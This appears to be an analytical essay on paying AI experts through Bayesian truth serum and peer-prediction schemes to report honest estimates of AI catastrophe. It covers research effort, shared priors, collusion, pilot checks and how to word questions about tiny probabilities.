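| Low | +0.08 | 0.00 | −0.26 |
| Medium | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| High | −0.26 | 0.00 | +0.08 |

Honest answers earn the most in every row of the table, but small lies lose little. At $50 a point, an expert who believes "high" loses about $4 by answering "medium" and about $17 by answering "low". Proper scoring rules also penalise small distortions lightly. Experts who want to sound moderate are the most likely to shade their answers, and they face the smallest penalty in the table.

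"Medium" always scores zero in this example because everyone knows that 30% of experts will choose it. A sincere answer can still earn nothing if colleagues can't learn anything from it about the rest of the group.

Prelec admits that it is unrealistic to assume that experts receive their signals independently. Researchers read the same papers and talk to one another, so a second worried expert may add much less evidence than an independent one would.

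### When research pays

The theorem applies to people who already have an opinion. Cvitanić and colleagues assume that answering takes no effort, and *An Information Theoretic Framework* makes the same assumption. An expert who has not thought about AI catastrophe has to decide whether to start, and analyzing that decision requires a separate calculation.

The usual model treats respondents as maximising their expected payment minus the cost of their effort. Research is then worthwhile if

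payment per point × (expected score with research − expected score without it) > cost of the research

In the example with strong and weak evidence, suppose that an expert must do some research to form a high or low estimate, and that all the other experts have done theirs. An expert who skips the research knows only that the evidence is equally likely to be strong or weak. The answer with the highest expected score is then "low", and the best prediction is that 40% of the others will answer "high". The table shows expected scores with α = 1, including those for an expert who finds out exactly how strong the evidence is.

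| What the expert knows | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the common prior | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| One ordinary signal | +0.07 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| How strong the evidence is | +0.29 | 0.00 | +0.29 |

Experts with better information earn more because that information does more to improve an imagined colleague's forecast and also produces better predictions. Ordinary research raises an expert's total score by 0.135 points, worth $6.77 at $50 a point, which might pay for ten minutes of their time. The surveyor would have to pay about $740 a point to make $100 worth of research worthwhile.

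The incentive is weaker still if other experts are careless. If half of them skip the research and answer "low", the gain falls from 0.135 to 0.079 points, or $3.96. If nobody else does the research, the gain is zero, because their answers no longer depend on the evidence and studying it does not help to predict them. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* describes this as a threshold for a wider family of payment schemes. Each respondent makes the effort only if enough others seem likely to do so, and the more effort the work takes, the more others are needed. Experts therefore have to trust one another to be careful as well as honest.

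Experts can usually choose how much research to do before answering. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) models this choice with a cost that rises with the square of effort, and compares payment schemes by the smallest budget that will produce a given level of effort. Under this model, each extra hour of work requires a larger payment than the last. If the expected score rose in proportion to effort, a surveyor who wanted twice as much effort from each expert would have to double the payment per point.

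### Cheap signals that experts share

The expert in the table who knows how strong the evidence is earns 0.29 points because the strength of the evidence indicates how many colleagues hold a high estimate. Someone who had never studied the subject but had seen the survey results in advance could earn the same score. The truth serum rewards information about the distribution of opinions, and information about the world raises a score only to the extent that it helps predict that distribution.

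Cvitanić and colleagues recognise this problem in a survey of economists about inflation. The economists who best estimate how many colleagues will predict high inflation are not necessarily the best at predicting inflation. The gap between these two skills may be wider for AI catastrophe, because economists can use monthly inflation figures to correct their mistakes, but experts have nothing comparable for correcting their beliefs about extinction.

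Reporting an original discovery can even lower a respondent's pay. Suppose that an expert in the strong-or-weak example starts with a low estimate, then finds a convincing, unpublished reason to think catastrophe likely. The expert is sure that nobody else knows of it, so it does not change what they expect others to say. They still expect a score of +0.05 for answering "low" and −0.28 for answering "high", so reporting the discovery would lower their expected pay by about $16. This expert's answer would be the most useful, but the expert no longer satisfies the impersonally informative condition.

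*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows how a whole group can be rewarded for careless answers. Its main example is students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort, or glance at its length and formatting, which takes none. Everyone who glances sees the same thing, so their grades agree, and a scheme that compares grades with one another may reward them at least as well as careful readers. The students may therefore all prefer to glance.

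Gao and colleagues prove that every scheme in a broad class has this weakness in some situation. These schemes work for any group of three or more without knowledge of how signals are distributed, and they calculate pay only from respondents' reports. The proof considers two signals that the scheme could elicit, where the better-paid one takes no effort to obtain and is useless, while the other takes effort and is valuable. The scheme cannot detect which one people are reporting. Prelec's original truth serum is outside this class because its guarantee requires an unlimited number of respondents, but its formula has the same weakness.

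For AI experts, the signal that takes no effort might be a number they remember reading. Suppose, again with invented figures, that every expert remembers either a high or a low published estimate. It is equally likely that 90% remember the high one or that 10% do, and the remembered number is unrelated to the strength of the evidence. If all the experts report what they remember, each expects an information score of +0.15, about twice the average of +0.07 they would expect if they all did the research and reported honestly. With α = 1 the total scores average zero in both cases, but the experts who rely on memory have skipped the work of research.

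One conscientious expert can't easily break this pattern either. If everyone else reports a remembered number, an expert who answers from the evidence expects a score of −0.25, because the evidence does not predict what others remember. That is about 0.39 points, or $20, less than the expert would expect from reporting a remembered number too, and the research also takes effort. The surveyor would see some answers turn out surprisingly common, as if the group had real information.

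If the number is so familiar that everyone writes 5% and expects everyone else to write 5%, all the scores are zero, and nobody earns money or has a reason to think harder. The AI Impacts result is uncomfortably close to this, since respondents who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as the rest.

Gao and colleagues show that a shortcut can earn more than honest work, but they do not show that a particular group will find it. For the shortcut to work, experts who answer in private would each have to expect the others to take it. A published estimate may also contain real evidence, and an expert who studies it and is persuaded is not cheating.

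The truth serum can also reward expertise that a simpler scheme would punish. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, use the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. If respondents were paid for agreeing with each other, those who knew this would do better to say Florida. Suppose instead that the surveyor uses the truth serum. In this example, whose figures are also invented, 20% of respondents know the answer and predict that 20% will say Maine, while the other 80% say Florida and predict that 5% will say Maine. Maine would then score +1.11 and Florida −0.14. The experts score higher because they know both the right answer and the common mistake, while the others do not know there is a better answer.

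Kong and Schoenebeck build a different payment scheme on that advantage. They assume that better-informed people know what less-informed people believe, as a careful grader can guess what grade a hasty one would give. Respondents give their own answer and may also report what someone who made less effort would say. An AI expert could report an estimate of 20% and add that a colleague in a hurry would write 5%. The scheme pays more for information that careful respondents add to the hasty view. But when there is only one question, the surveyor must already know how the levels of information are related. In a survey about AI catastrophe, the surveyor would have to decide in advance which experts' reasoning is more advanced.

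Respondents may also ask an AI model for answers, which takes little effort. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the surveyor put the same questions to a model and reward only the agreement between people that its answers do not explain. Each respondent earns a bonus for agreeing with another person on a question, and is penalized for agreeing with that person's answer to a different question on which the model gave the same answer. For someone who copies the model, the bonuses and penalties roughly cancel. Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five models. After accounting for the answers from the surveyor's copy of the same model, they found that people's answers were more closely related to one another than the models' answers were. The method can therefore catch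 people who copy or guess on some questions, but not everyone who combines a model's answers with their own in a more calculated way. It also needs many similar questions, so it might suit a long survey about many AI risks but not a single question about catastrophe.

Gao and colleagues prefer to check some answers against a trusted source and pay a fixed amount for the rest. They calculate how often the surveyor must check. For example, if a careful answer earns $50 more than a careless one when checked, and taking care costs the respondent $10, the surveyor must check at least 20% of answers. They also prove that adding payments based on other people's answers, under any such scheme that they know of, never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the most profitable equilibrium for everyone. The threat of a check works because respondents don't know which answers the surveyor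 will choose, but they do know that the surveyor can never check an answer about human extinction.

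## Where the assumptions fail among AI experts

AI experts do not exactly meet the conditions of Prelec's theorem. Small departures only weaken the incentive to answer honestly, but larger ones can reverse it, so that an expert can expect a higher score from lying. A surveyor can often detect such departures in the data, because every respondent also predicts how others will answer.

### Experts who start from different places

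The best evidence on whether AI experts share a prior comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Both groups spent eight weeks reading background material, arguing online and by video, and looking for possible events before 2030 that would change their minds.

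At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would discover, before 2030, that AI systems could act autonomously and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated that learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

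People with a common prior should not disagree like this. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people share a prior, and each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows, and so on, their probabilities must be equal, even if neither has heard the other's evidence. A sceptic who learns that a well-informed person's estimate is 25% should treat it as a sign of evidence the sceptic lacks, and move towards it.

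One reply is that the participants never fully shared their evidence. Eight weeks is too short to pass on the impressions of a whole career, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project, compared with 80 for the median sceptic. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Incomplete sharing explains why the arguments had little effect, but not why the other side's estimates, which everyone could see, also had so little. Perhaps the participants doubted that the other side reasoned well, which would be a sensible reason not to change their own estimates. But the truth serum does not allow for that either, because its theorem requires each expert to know that the others would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

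The institute traced part of the disagreement to general outlook. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. These views differed before participants looked at any evidence about AI.

The project had only 22 participants, and they were chosen because they disagreed, so a typical panel would probably be less divided. The project also measured beliefs about AI, whereas the truth serum requires respondents to share a prior about how answers are distributed. Experts could disagree about extinction and still agree about how many of their colleagues are worried. But their beliefs about AI often affect how they expect their colleagues to answer.

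Suppose that every expert runs one test of today's methods of controlling AI, and a surveyor asks whether the result was alarming. As in the earlier example, 60% of tests are alarming if the methods will fail, and 20% are alarming if they will work. This time, half the experts are pessimists, who initially put the chance of failure at 90%, and half are optimists, who put it at 10%. The table shows an expert's expected information scores in a very large panel where everyone else answers honestly.

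| Expert | Real result | Score for honesty | Score for lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | Alarming | +0.40 | −0.32 |
| Pessimist | Reassuring | −0.23 | +0.26 |
| Optimist | Alarming | −0.32 | +0.14 |
| Optimist | Reassuring | +0.27 | −0.52 |

A pessimist with a reassuring result still puts the chance of failure at 82%, and so expects 53% of colleagues to report an alarming result. Optimists predict only 22% or 30%, which lowers the geometric mean of the group's predictions. The pessimist therefore expects "alarming" to be surprisingly common and, if each point pays $50, can expect to earn $24 more by falsely reporting it. An optimist with an alarming result can expect to gain $23 by hiding it. Both lies support the expert's starting view, so the payments would make the panel look more divided than its test results justify.

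The experts' predictions would show that they don't share a common prior. Among those who honestly report a reassuring result, pessimists predict that 53% of experts will report an alarming one, while optimists predict 22%. With a common prior, the two groups would make the same prediction. Lehmann points out that the truth serum makes it easy to check for a common prior, "but no study has reported doing so", and that public datasets from other research often show very different priors.

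Even experts who share a prior may interpret the same observation differently and so end with different posteriors, the beliefs they hold after seeing the evidence. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, say they know of "no scenario where the common posterior assumption is reasonable". Their scheme has no prediction question and pays people for matching another respondent's answer, with higher payments for rarer answers. People may update differently as long as each observation raises the expected share of the corresponding answer by a larger factor than that of any other answer. An expert in the strong-or-weak example meets this condition, because forming a high estimate raises the expected share of "high" from 40% to 50%, a factor of 1.25, and lowers that of "low" from 60% to 50%, a factor of 0.83. But the scheme still assumes a common prior, so it would not help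 with the pessimists and optimists. Its strongest guarantee also requires the surveyor to know roughly what that prior is.

Another variant, the divergence-based truth serum, penalises respondents whose predictions do not fit their answers. Lehmann lists it as working without a common prior. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) describes a mechanism of the same name that assumes respondents share a prior unknown to the surveyor. Anyone using the variant on a divided panel should therefore check which version they have. If the surveyor can identify the camps in advance, a simpler precaution is to survey them separately and score each expert only against their own camp.

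### The same answer from different communities

The theorem also requires the question to be impersonally informative, meaning that people who give the same answer make the same predictions about how their colleagues will answer. AI experts may not meet this condition, because views of the risk differ between research communities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts how far they agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Average agreement was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among engineers. A safety researcher who found recent results reassuring and an engineer who found them frightening could both say 10% but expect different answers from their colleagues.

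Prelec illustrates the problem with a survey of people at an art exhibition, some of whom are critics. In this version, which uses invented figures, one visitor in five is a critic, and the exhibition is equally likely to be original or conventional. A critic has an 80% chance of liking an original exhibition and a 20% chance of liking a conventional one. Other visitors have a 20% chance of liking an original exhibition and a 60% chance of liking a conventional one. The survey asks only whether people liked the exhibition.

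| Real opinion | Expected score for "liked it" | Expected score for "disliked it" |
|---|---|---|
| Critic who liked it | −0.14 | +0.07 |
| Critic who disliked it | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Other visitor who liked it | +0.07 | −0.08 |
| Other visitor who disliked it | −0.09 | +0.03 |

Every critic does better by lying, because a critic's own opinion is evidence that the opposite opinion is more common than the group thinks. A critic who liked the exhibition, for example, concludes that it is probably original and therefore that most people disliked it.

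Prelec's remedy is to also ask which group each person belongs to, so that "critic who liked it" becomes one of four possible answers. Each person then predicts what share of people will give each answer.

| Real opinion | Critic, liked | Critic, disliked | Other, liked | Other, disliked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic who liked it | +0.15 | −0.53 | −0.39 | +0.12 |
| Critic who disliked it | −0.52 | +0.16 | +0.15 | −0.21 |
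| Other visitor who liked it | −0.46 | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| Other visitor who disliked it | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.27 | +0.05 |

The honest answer now scores highest in every row, but sometimes by very little. A critic who disliked the exhibition loses only about 30 cents, at $50 a point, by posing as an ordinary visitor who liked it. If the surveyor already knows who the critics are, they can lie only about their opinion, which costs them about 0.68 points, or $34. Surveyors of AI experts should therefore classify respondents by employer and publications, not by what they say about themselves.

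The remedy makes the prediction question longer, because three ranges of probability and three communities give nine possible answers. In a panel of 100, some of those answers will have very few respondents. Respondents would probably find it easier to predict the answers of each community separately. The surveyor can then multiply each prediction by that community's share of the panel.

These predictions are meaningful only if respondents know who is on the panel. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of 327 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They said whether they agreed with a series of statements and predicted how many of their peers would. 74% agreed that private firms have too much influence on the field, over 15 percentage points more than they had predicted. But academics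 made up 73% of the sample, and 82% of them agreed, compared with 58% of people in industry, so a respondent could have judged opinion in the field correctly and still mispredicted the sample's answers. Telling respondents how many people from each community will take part removes this source of error.

Research groups create a similar difficulty. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* includes a symmetric prior among the truth serum's assumptions, meaning that swapping any two respondents would leave everyone's expectations unchanged. An expert at an AI company, where everyone sees the same internal results, does not see other respondents as interchangeable, because the expert's own opinion is strong evidence about colleagues' opinions and weak evidence about everyone else's. People with the same employer would therefore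 give unusually similar answers. The surveyor can treat each large employer as a community, but this adds still more categories.

### When everyone has read the last survey

The truth serum also depends on experts not knowing how their colleagues will answer. If they knew exactly, their own opinions would not affect their predictions, and they would have no reason to expect an honest answer to be surprisingly common.

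In the strong-or-weak example, the share of experts with a high estimate was either 60% or 20%. Suppose published surveys have since ruled out every share except 42% and 38%, which are still equally likely. An expert with a high estimate now predicts that 40.1% of colleagues share it, and an expert with a low estimate predicts that 39.9% of colleagues have a high one.

| Real estimate "high" | Possible shares 60% and 20% | Possible shares 42% and 38% |
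|---|---|---|
| Expected score for honesty | +0.11 | +0.0012 |
| Expected score for lying | −0.19 | −0.0022 |
| Gain from honesty | 0.30 | 0.0035 |
| Gain at $50 a point | $15 | 17 cents |

The gap between the possible shares is a tenth of its earlier size, but the gain from honesty is about a ninetieth of its earlier size. The gain shrinks more because the gap determines both how much experts can learn about others from their own opinion and how much the scores depend on the result.

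Paying more per point is a poor solution. Restoring the $15 gain would require paying about $4,300 a point. An honest expert with a high estimate would then win $210 or lose $220 on the information score, with almost equal probability. Someone who predicted 35% when the share turned out to be 42% would lose $45 on the prediction score, three times the gain from honesty.

AI experts may know less about each other than this example assumes. In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, only 17% of respondents agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average respondents predicted that 47% would agree. Similarly, 82% wanted more use of insights from other disciplines, while the average prediction was 53%. Predictions on questions about artificial general intelligence were much closer to the actual results. If experts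 misjudge each other's opinions about catastrophe as badly as those about scaling, the gaps between predicted and actual answers would still be large enough for the truth serum to use. But experts have since been able to read repeated surveys on extinction, so they may now predict each other's answers more accurately.

Publishing detailed results also supports one assumption while weakening another. It gives experts something closer to a common prior, and Faltings and colleagues rely on this by publishing the answers after each round so that people can adopt them as their prior. But the more precisely experts know the distribution of opinions, the less they can infer about it from their own. A surveyor with a standing panel can ask new questions in each round, or delay publishing results until the next round has closed. A long delay may be hard to defend if the estimates will affect public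 policy.

When published results have removed the incentive to answer truthfully, respondents will predict figures close to the last published ones, and their predictions will be almost the same regardless of their own answers. Information scores will be close to zero.

### Agreements to answer falsely

Experts are unlikely to agree to swap the labels "high" and "low", but they could all shift their answers in another way without planning to. Suppose the possible answers are "below 0.1%", "0.1% to 1%", "1% to 10%" and "above 10%". Suppose also that nobody believes the lowest range is right, and that every expert habitually names the range below the one they believe. If they all know about the habit, their predictions of each other's answers shift down too. The shares, predictions and scores would be the same as in an honest survey, but the estimates would be about ten times too low.

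The habit might resemble the softened public language that Jacob Coxon described among AI executives and senior researchers. No check on the survey's own data would detect it, so the surveyor would need outside data for comparison, such as answers the same people gave under stronger anonymity.

If some experts do believe the risk is in the lowest range, they cannot answer any lower, so the two lowest groups give the same answer. The answers then contain less information, and the average information score falls slightly. In the earlier example with low, medium and high estimates, it would fall from 0.058 to 0.044, a drop worth 70 cents a person at $50 a point. With α = 1, the total payment would not fall.

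Respondents who openly collude can do much better if the surveyor has set α below 1. Suppose they all give the same answer and all predict a tiny share, y, for it. The actual share is 100%, so each person's information score is ln(1/y) and their prediction score is −α × ln(1/y). The total is

(1 − α) × ln(1/y)

With α = 0.5 and y = 1%, that is 2.3 points each, or $115 at $50 a point. With the same α, members of an honest group in the strong-or-weak example would average about $1.81 each.

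Prelec's claim that this kind of collusion earns nothing is correct if α = 1 or if the colluders predict honestly, which makes y 100%. Collusion that does earn points is not an equilibrium. In a panel of 100, a colluder who secretly predicted 100% instead of 1% would gain about 2.26 points, and if everyone did so, all the scores would be zero. The colluders therefore need an agreement they can enforce, perhaps by showing one another their completed forms. A floor on predictions limits the gain. With α = 0.5 and a floor of 10%, they could earn at most about 1.15 points each.

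This is a strong reason to keep α at 1, since a lower value gives honest groups a small bonus but also makes a much larger fraud possible. However, α = 1 protects only the budget, and a bloc can still take money from honest respondents. Suppose that 30 of the 100 experts in the strong-or-weak example pool their evidence and work out whether it is strong or weak. They agree on one answer and correctly predict the resulting share of respondents who give each answer. The other 70 answer honestly and don't know about the bloc.

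| Evidence | What the bloc answers | Panel's actual share for that answer | Gain for each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | "High" | 72% | +0.37 ($18) |
| Weak | "Low" | 86% | +0.22 ($11) |
| Strong | "Low" | 58% | +0.02 ($1) |

The bloc profits because its members know about a large group of identical answers that nobody else could predict. In the last row they gain slightly even though most of them are lying. A surveyor can reduce this risk by limiting how many respondents come from one employer and keeping the list of participants private.

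*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people would find dishonest equilibria under a related payment scheme. The study recruited 1,988 online workers for 861 games with a Halloween story. In each round, a computer picked one of two houses at random, and each player secretly received a sweet from it. One house gave an M&M 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise gave a gummy bear. Players then told a clown which sweet they had, and the clown paid each player based on that player's claim and the other players' claims. Players could not talk to each other but could see a summary of earlier claims. A game lasted 20 or 30 rounds, and each player received $1 plus their average reward per round.

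| Payment rule | Average reward if all are honest | Reward if all make the same claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reward for all claiming M&Ms | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&Ms, and 5% with everyone honest |
| Equal reward for either shared claim | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears, and under 4% with everyone honest |
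| Identical claims not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game ended with everyone honest |
| Low reward for identical claims | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game ended with everyone honest |
| Fixed pay, one player alone | $0.90 | not applicable | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

The truth serum does not pay people more for all giving the same answer, so the first two rules are weak evidence about it. Under the fourth rule, which is a closer comparison, honesty was the best-paid of the obvious equilibria and paid over three times as much as identical claims, yet no group settled on it.

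The experiment also differed from a survey of experts in ways that encouraged lying. Players could learn from one another over many rounds, and Lehmann notes that telling the truth took no effort, which favoured fixed pay. Experts who answer a single survey cannot learn this way. Members of a standing panel, who answer many surveys and can read the results, are more like the players.

*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* proposes a "Disagreement Mechanism" to deal with multiple equilibria when the surveyor does not know the prior. *An Information Theoretic Framework* reports that, with more than six respondents, the mechanism pays them more in the honest equilibrium than in any other where everyone follows the same rule, though the proof implies that equilibria where everyone swaps the answer labels must be an exception. Given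 the Halloween experiment, a surveyor should want evidence that people respond to this advantage before relying on it.

### Checks to run on the data

A surveyor should run these checks on a pilot survey before promising payments to the full panel. The pilot should ask for exact percentages, because the 20-point ranges that the language researchers used for their predictions can hide large differences between people.

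1. **Do people who give the same answer make the same predictions?** Some scatter is normal. The language researchers' predictions were wrong by around 20 percentage points on average, and those who felt completely confident had the largest errors. Random mistakes should not follow any pattern. If predictions within one answer differ by community or employer, the surveyor should suspect different priors or a question that means different things to different groups.
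2. **Do people predict a larger share for their own answer than others do?** For each answer, the surveyor compares the average prediction of those who chose it with that of everybody else. If there is no difference, the truth serum gives them little or no reason to be honest.
3. **Do each person's predictions favour the answer they gave?** The surveyor divides each of the person's predicted shares by the group's geometric mean for that answer. The answer they gave should usually have the highest ratio. The pessimist with a reassuring result fails this test if the methods are going to fail, with a ratio of 1.37 for "alarming" (53% divided by 39%) and 0.84 for "reassuring". A failure suggests that an honest respondent had a reason to lie, but somebody who did lie may pass.
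4. **Do people with the same employer give the same answer and make unusually accurate predictions?** One or two such people may simply be well informed. A large group that foresaw a result everyone else missed may have arranged it.
5. **Would honesty have paid when the surveyor knows the truth?** The surveyor can add a few questions whose honest answers are on record, such as whether a respondent has signed a particular public letter, and compare the scores for true and false answers. Lehmann cites a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues in which honest respondents did not maximise their expected rewards.

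A question with three or more possible answers also allows a direct test of the common prior. If everyone starts from the same beliefs and regards the others as interchangeable, the probability that one colleague says "low" and another says "medium" is the same as the probability of the reverse. This limits which sets of predictions are consistent with a common prior. As an invented example, suppose a pilot produces these average predictions.

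| Respondent's answer | Predicted share for "low" | For "medium" | For "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| High | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The data pass the second check, because the people who gave each answer predicted a higher share for it than the other groups did. To test the common prior, the surveyor multiplies three predictions in a loop: the share for "medium" predicted by those who said "low", the share for "high" predicted by those who said "medium", and the share for "low" predicted by those who said "high". The product is 35% × 25% × 20%, or 1.75%. The reverse loop, from "low" to "high" to "medium" and back to "low", gives 15% × 30% × 30%, or 1.35%.

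If the experts shared a prior, the two products would be equal, so no single prior could have produced these predictions exactly. Matching products would not prove that the experts share a prior, because differences between individuals can cancel out in the averages. A mismatch could also arise by chance, especially in a small pilot. To check for this, the surveyor can repeatedly resample the pilot respondents with replacement and recalculate both products for each sample. If the first product is larger in nearly every sample, chance is an unlikely explanation.

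## Writing questions about very small probabilities

A pilot can fail these checks because the question is vague. Under a proper scoring rule, the surveyor needs a definition of catastrophe that somebody can apply to the outcome. The truth serum scores answers before there is an outcome, so a surveyor may leave the definition loose. Two experts who understand "catastrophe" differently may then choose the same answer but expect different answers from their colleagues, which violates the impersonally informative condition. The surveyor also wouldn't know clearly which event the resulting probability refers to.

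### Which catastrophes to ask about

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find catastrophes that nobody has yet considered. One team writes detailed stories about disasters that have never happened. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely each disaster is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the estimates, and the process starts again with new stories. This is meant to avoid what the paper calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience.

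The model for this is an exercise the US government sets for insurers under its terrorism insurance programme. In one scenario, a car bomb goes off on a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and a light wind from the southwest spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. The insurers have to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. They don't have to estimate the probability of the bomb going off, which is practically zero for that corner at that hour, so the exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal.

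A survey about probabilities therefore needs questions about broader events than the stories describe. A dozen stories in which AI helps somebody release a pathogen could become one question about pandemics that AI helped cause. The surveyor should also ask about a catastrophe that AI causes in any way, to cover the stories that nobody wrote. Each respondent's answer to this general question should be at least as high as their answer for any single route, which gives the surveyor a simple consistency check.

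It is less clear whether respondents should read the stories. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the 2022 tournament, describes how people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once asked to think about them. Vivid stories could make this worse. Carpenter and colleagues expect stories to restrain pessimism, because spelling out the causes of an implausible disaster makes it look implausible. That may be true for underwriters, who price risks for a living, but not for survey respondents. Lehmann criticises the 2019 energy survey by Zhou and colleagues because the experts watched three videos of possible futures before forecasting, which may have influenced them. A cautious surveyor would use the stories to write the questions but not show them to respondents.

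### Harm, deadline and conditions

The threshold of harm in a question can change the estimate several-fold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the 2022 tournament's estimates for disasters from any cause by 2100. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Raising the threshold from catastrophe to extinction divided the experts' estimate by about three and the superforecasters' by nine, so how much the two groups disagree also depends on the threshold.

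Combining outcomes in one question also makes the answers harder to interpret. AI Impacts asks about extinction and severe disempowerment together, and acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the resulting probability is for extinction. Some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction in their comments. An insurer would need separate estimates, because people could still file claims after being disempowered.

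The question must also define what counts as caused by AI. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus, some experts will blame the terrorist and others the chatbot. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its question. The first was about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", the second was about the same outcome from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added a 100-year limit to the first. Grace and colleagues report medians of 5%, 10% and 5%. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second median should not be higher than the first. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The 100-year limit made no difference to the median, which suggests that many respondents were not thinking about a particular period.

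The deadline in a question determines how small a probability respondents have to estimate. The 2026 panel's medians of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 equate to between 0.06% and 0.09% a year in each period. A government setting an annual fee might want to ask about a single year, but experts would then have to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. They will probably find it easier to think about 20 years. The surveyor can convert the result to an annual rate if it is reasonable to assume the risk is spread evenly.

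Question writers can link an estimate to what developers do by adding a condition, such as a level of computing power. The 2026 panel's medians were at least five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress, but experts could argue for years about whether AI had matched "the best humans". The number of arithmetic operations used to train a system is easier to measure. However, better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations, so a threshold that describes an alarming system today may describe an ordinary one in 2035.

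Respondents also have to understand that they should assume the condition is true. Suppose an expert sees a 50% chance that somebody will train a system above the threshold, and a 4% chance of catastrophe if they do. The right answer is 4%, but the expert will answer 2% if they miss the word "assume". AI Impacts looks for this kind of misunderstanding by having test respondents explain aloud what they think each question means as they take the survey.

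### Percentages or odds

In a survey of the public linked to the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages. In a follow-up with a different response format, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

The second group answered in the form "1 in X", but AI Impacts points out that they had also first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The examples, the format, or both might have lowered the estimates. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement argued that the format did, because people meet "1 in a million" in connection with lotteries and percentages in connection with elections. Another suspected the examples and suggested testing this by showing some people examples of tiny probabilities as percentages and others examples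 of large probabilities as odds.

AI Impacts doubts that its experts say 5% when they mean something tiny. Someone who believes the probability is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave answers above 10%, and it would be odd if those were all confused attempts at tiny numbers. People who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher figures. These are good arguments against a simple rounding error, but weaker ones against the possibility that some respondents have no figure in mind until they see the form, and take their sense of scale from it.

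One of the institute's staff, commenting personally, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader replied that the effect on the public was so large that a smaller one could still matter. If asking for odds lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 100, a 5% risk would become 0.05%, and any fee based on it would fall by the same factor.

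A surveyor can test this in the pilot by randomly assigning respondents to four groups, which answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples. If the effect is close to as large as it is among the public, a few dozen people per group would be enough to detect it. If the main survey uses both formats, the surveyor should score each group separately, because respondents can only predict how others will answer the version they have seen themselves.

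### Choosing the ranges

If estimates run from 0.0001% to 50%, the surveyor could divide them into ranges of equal width or into logarithmic ranges, where each range's upper boundary is ten times its lower one. The table uses invented numbers to show how the same 100 experts might answer each version.

| Equal-width range | Experts | Logarithmic range | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 76 | Below 0.003% | 5 |
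| 10% to 20% | 12 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 7 |
| 20% to 30% | 6 | 0.03% to 0.3% | 15 |
| 30% to 40% | 3 | 0.3% to 3% | 33 |
| 40% to 50% | 3 | 3% to 30% | 34 |
| | | 30% or more | 6 |

With ranges of equal width, an expert who puts the risk at 0.0001% gives the same answer as one who puts it at 9%, which is 90,000 times higher. The logarithmic ranges separate them. Their boundaries are at multiples of 3 because people favour round numbers. If the boundaries were at 1% and 10%, many experts' estimates would fall exactly on one, and they would have to choose between two ranges.

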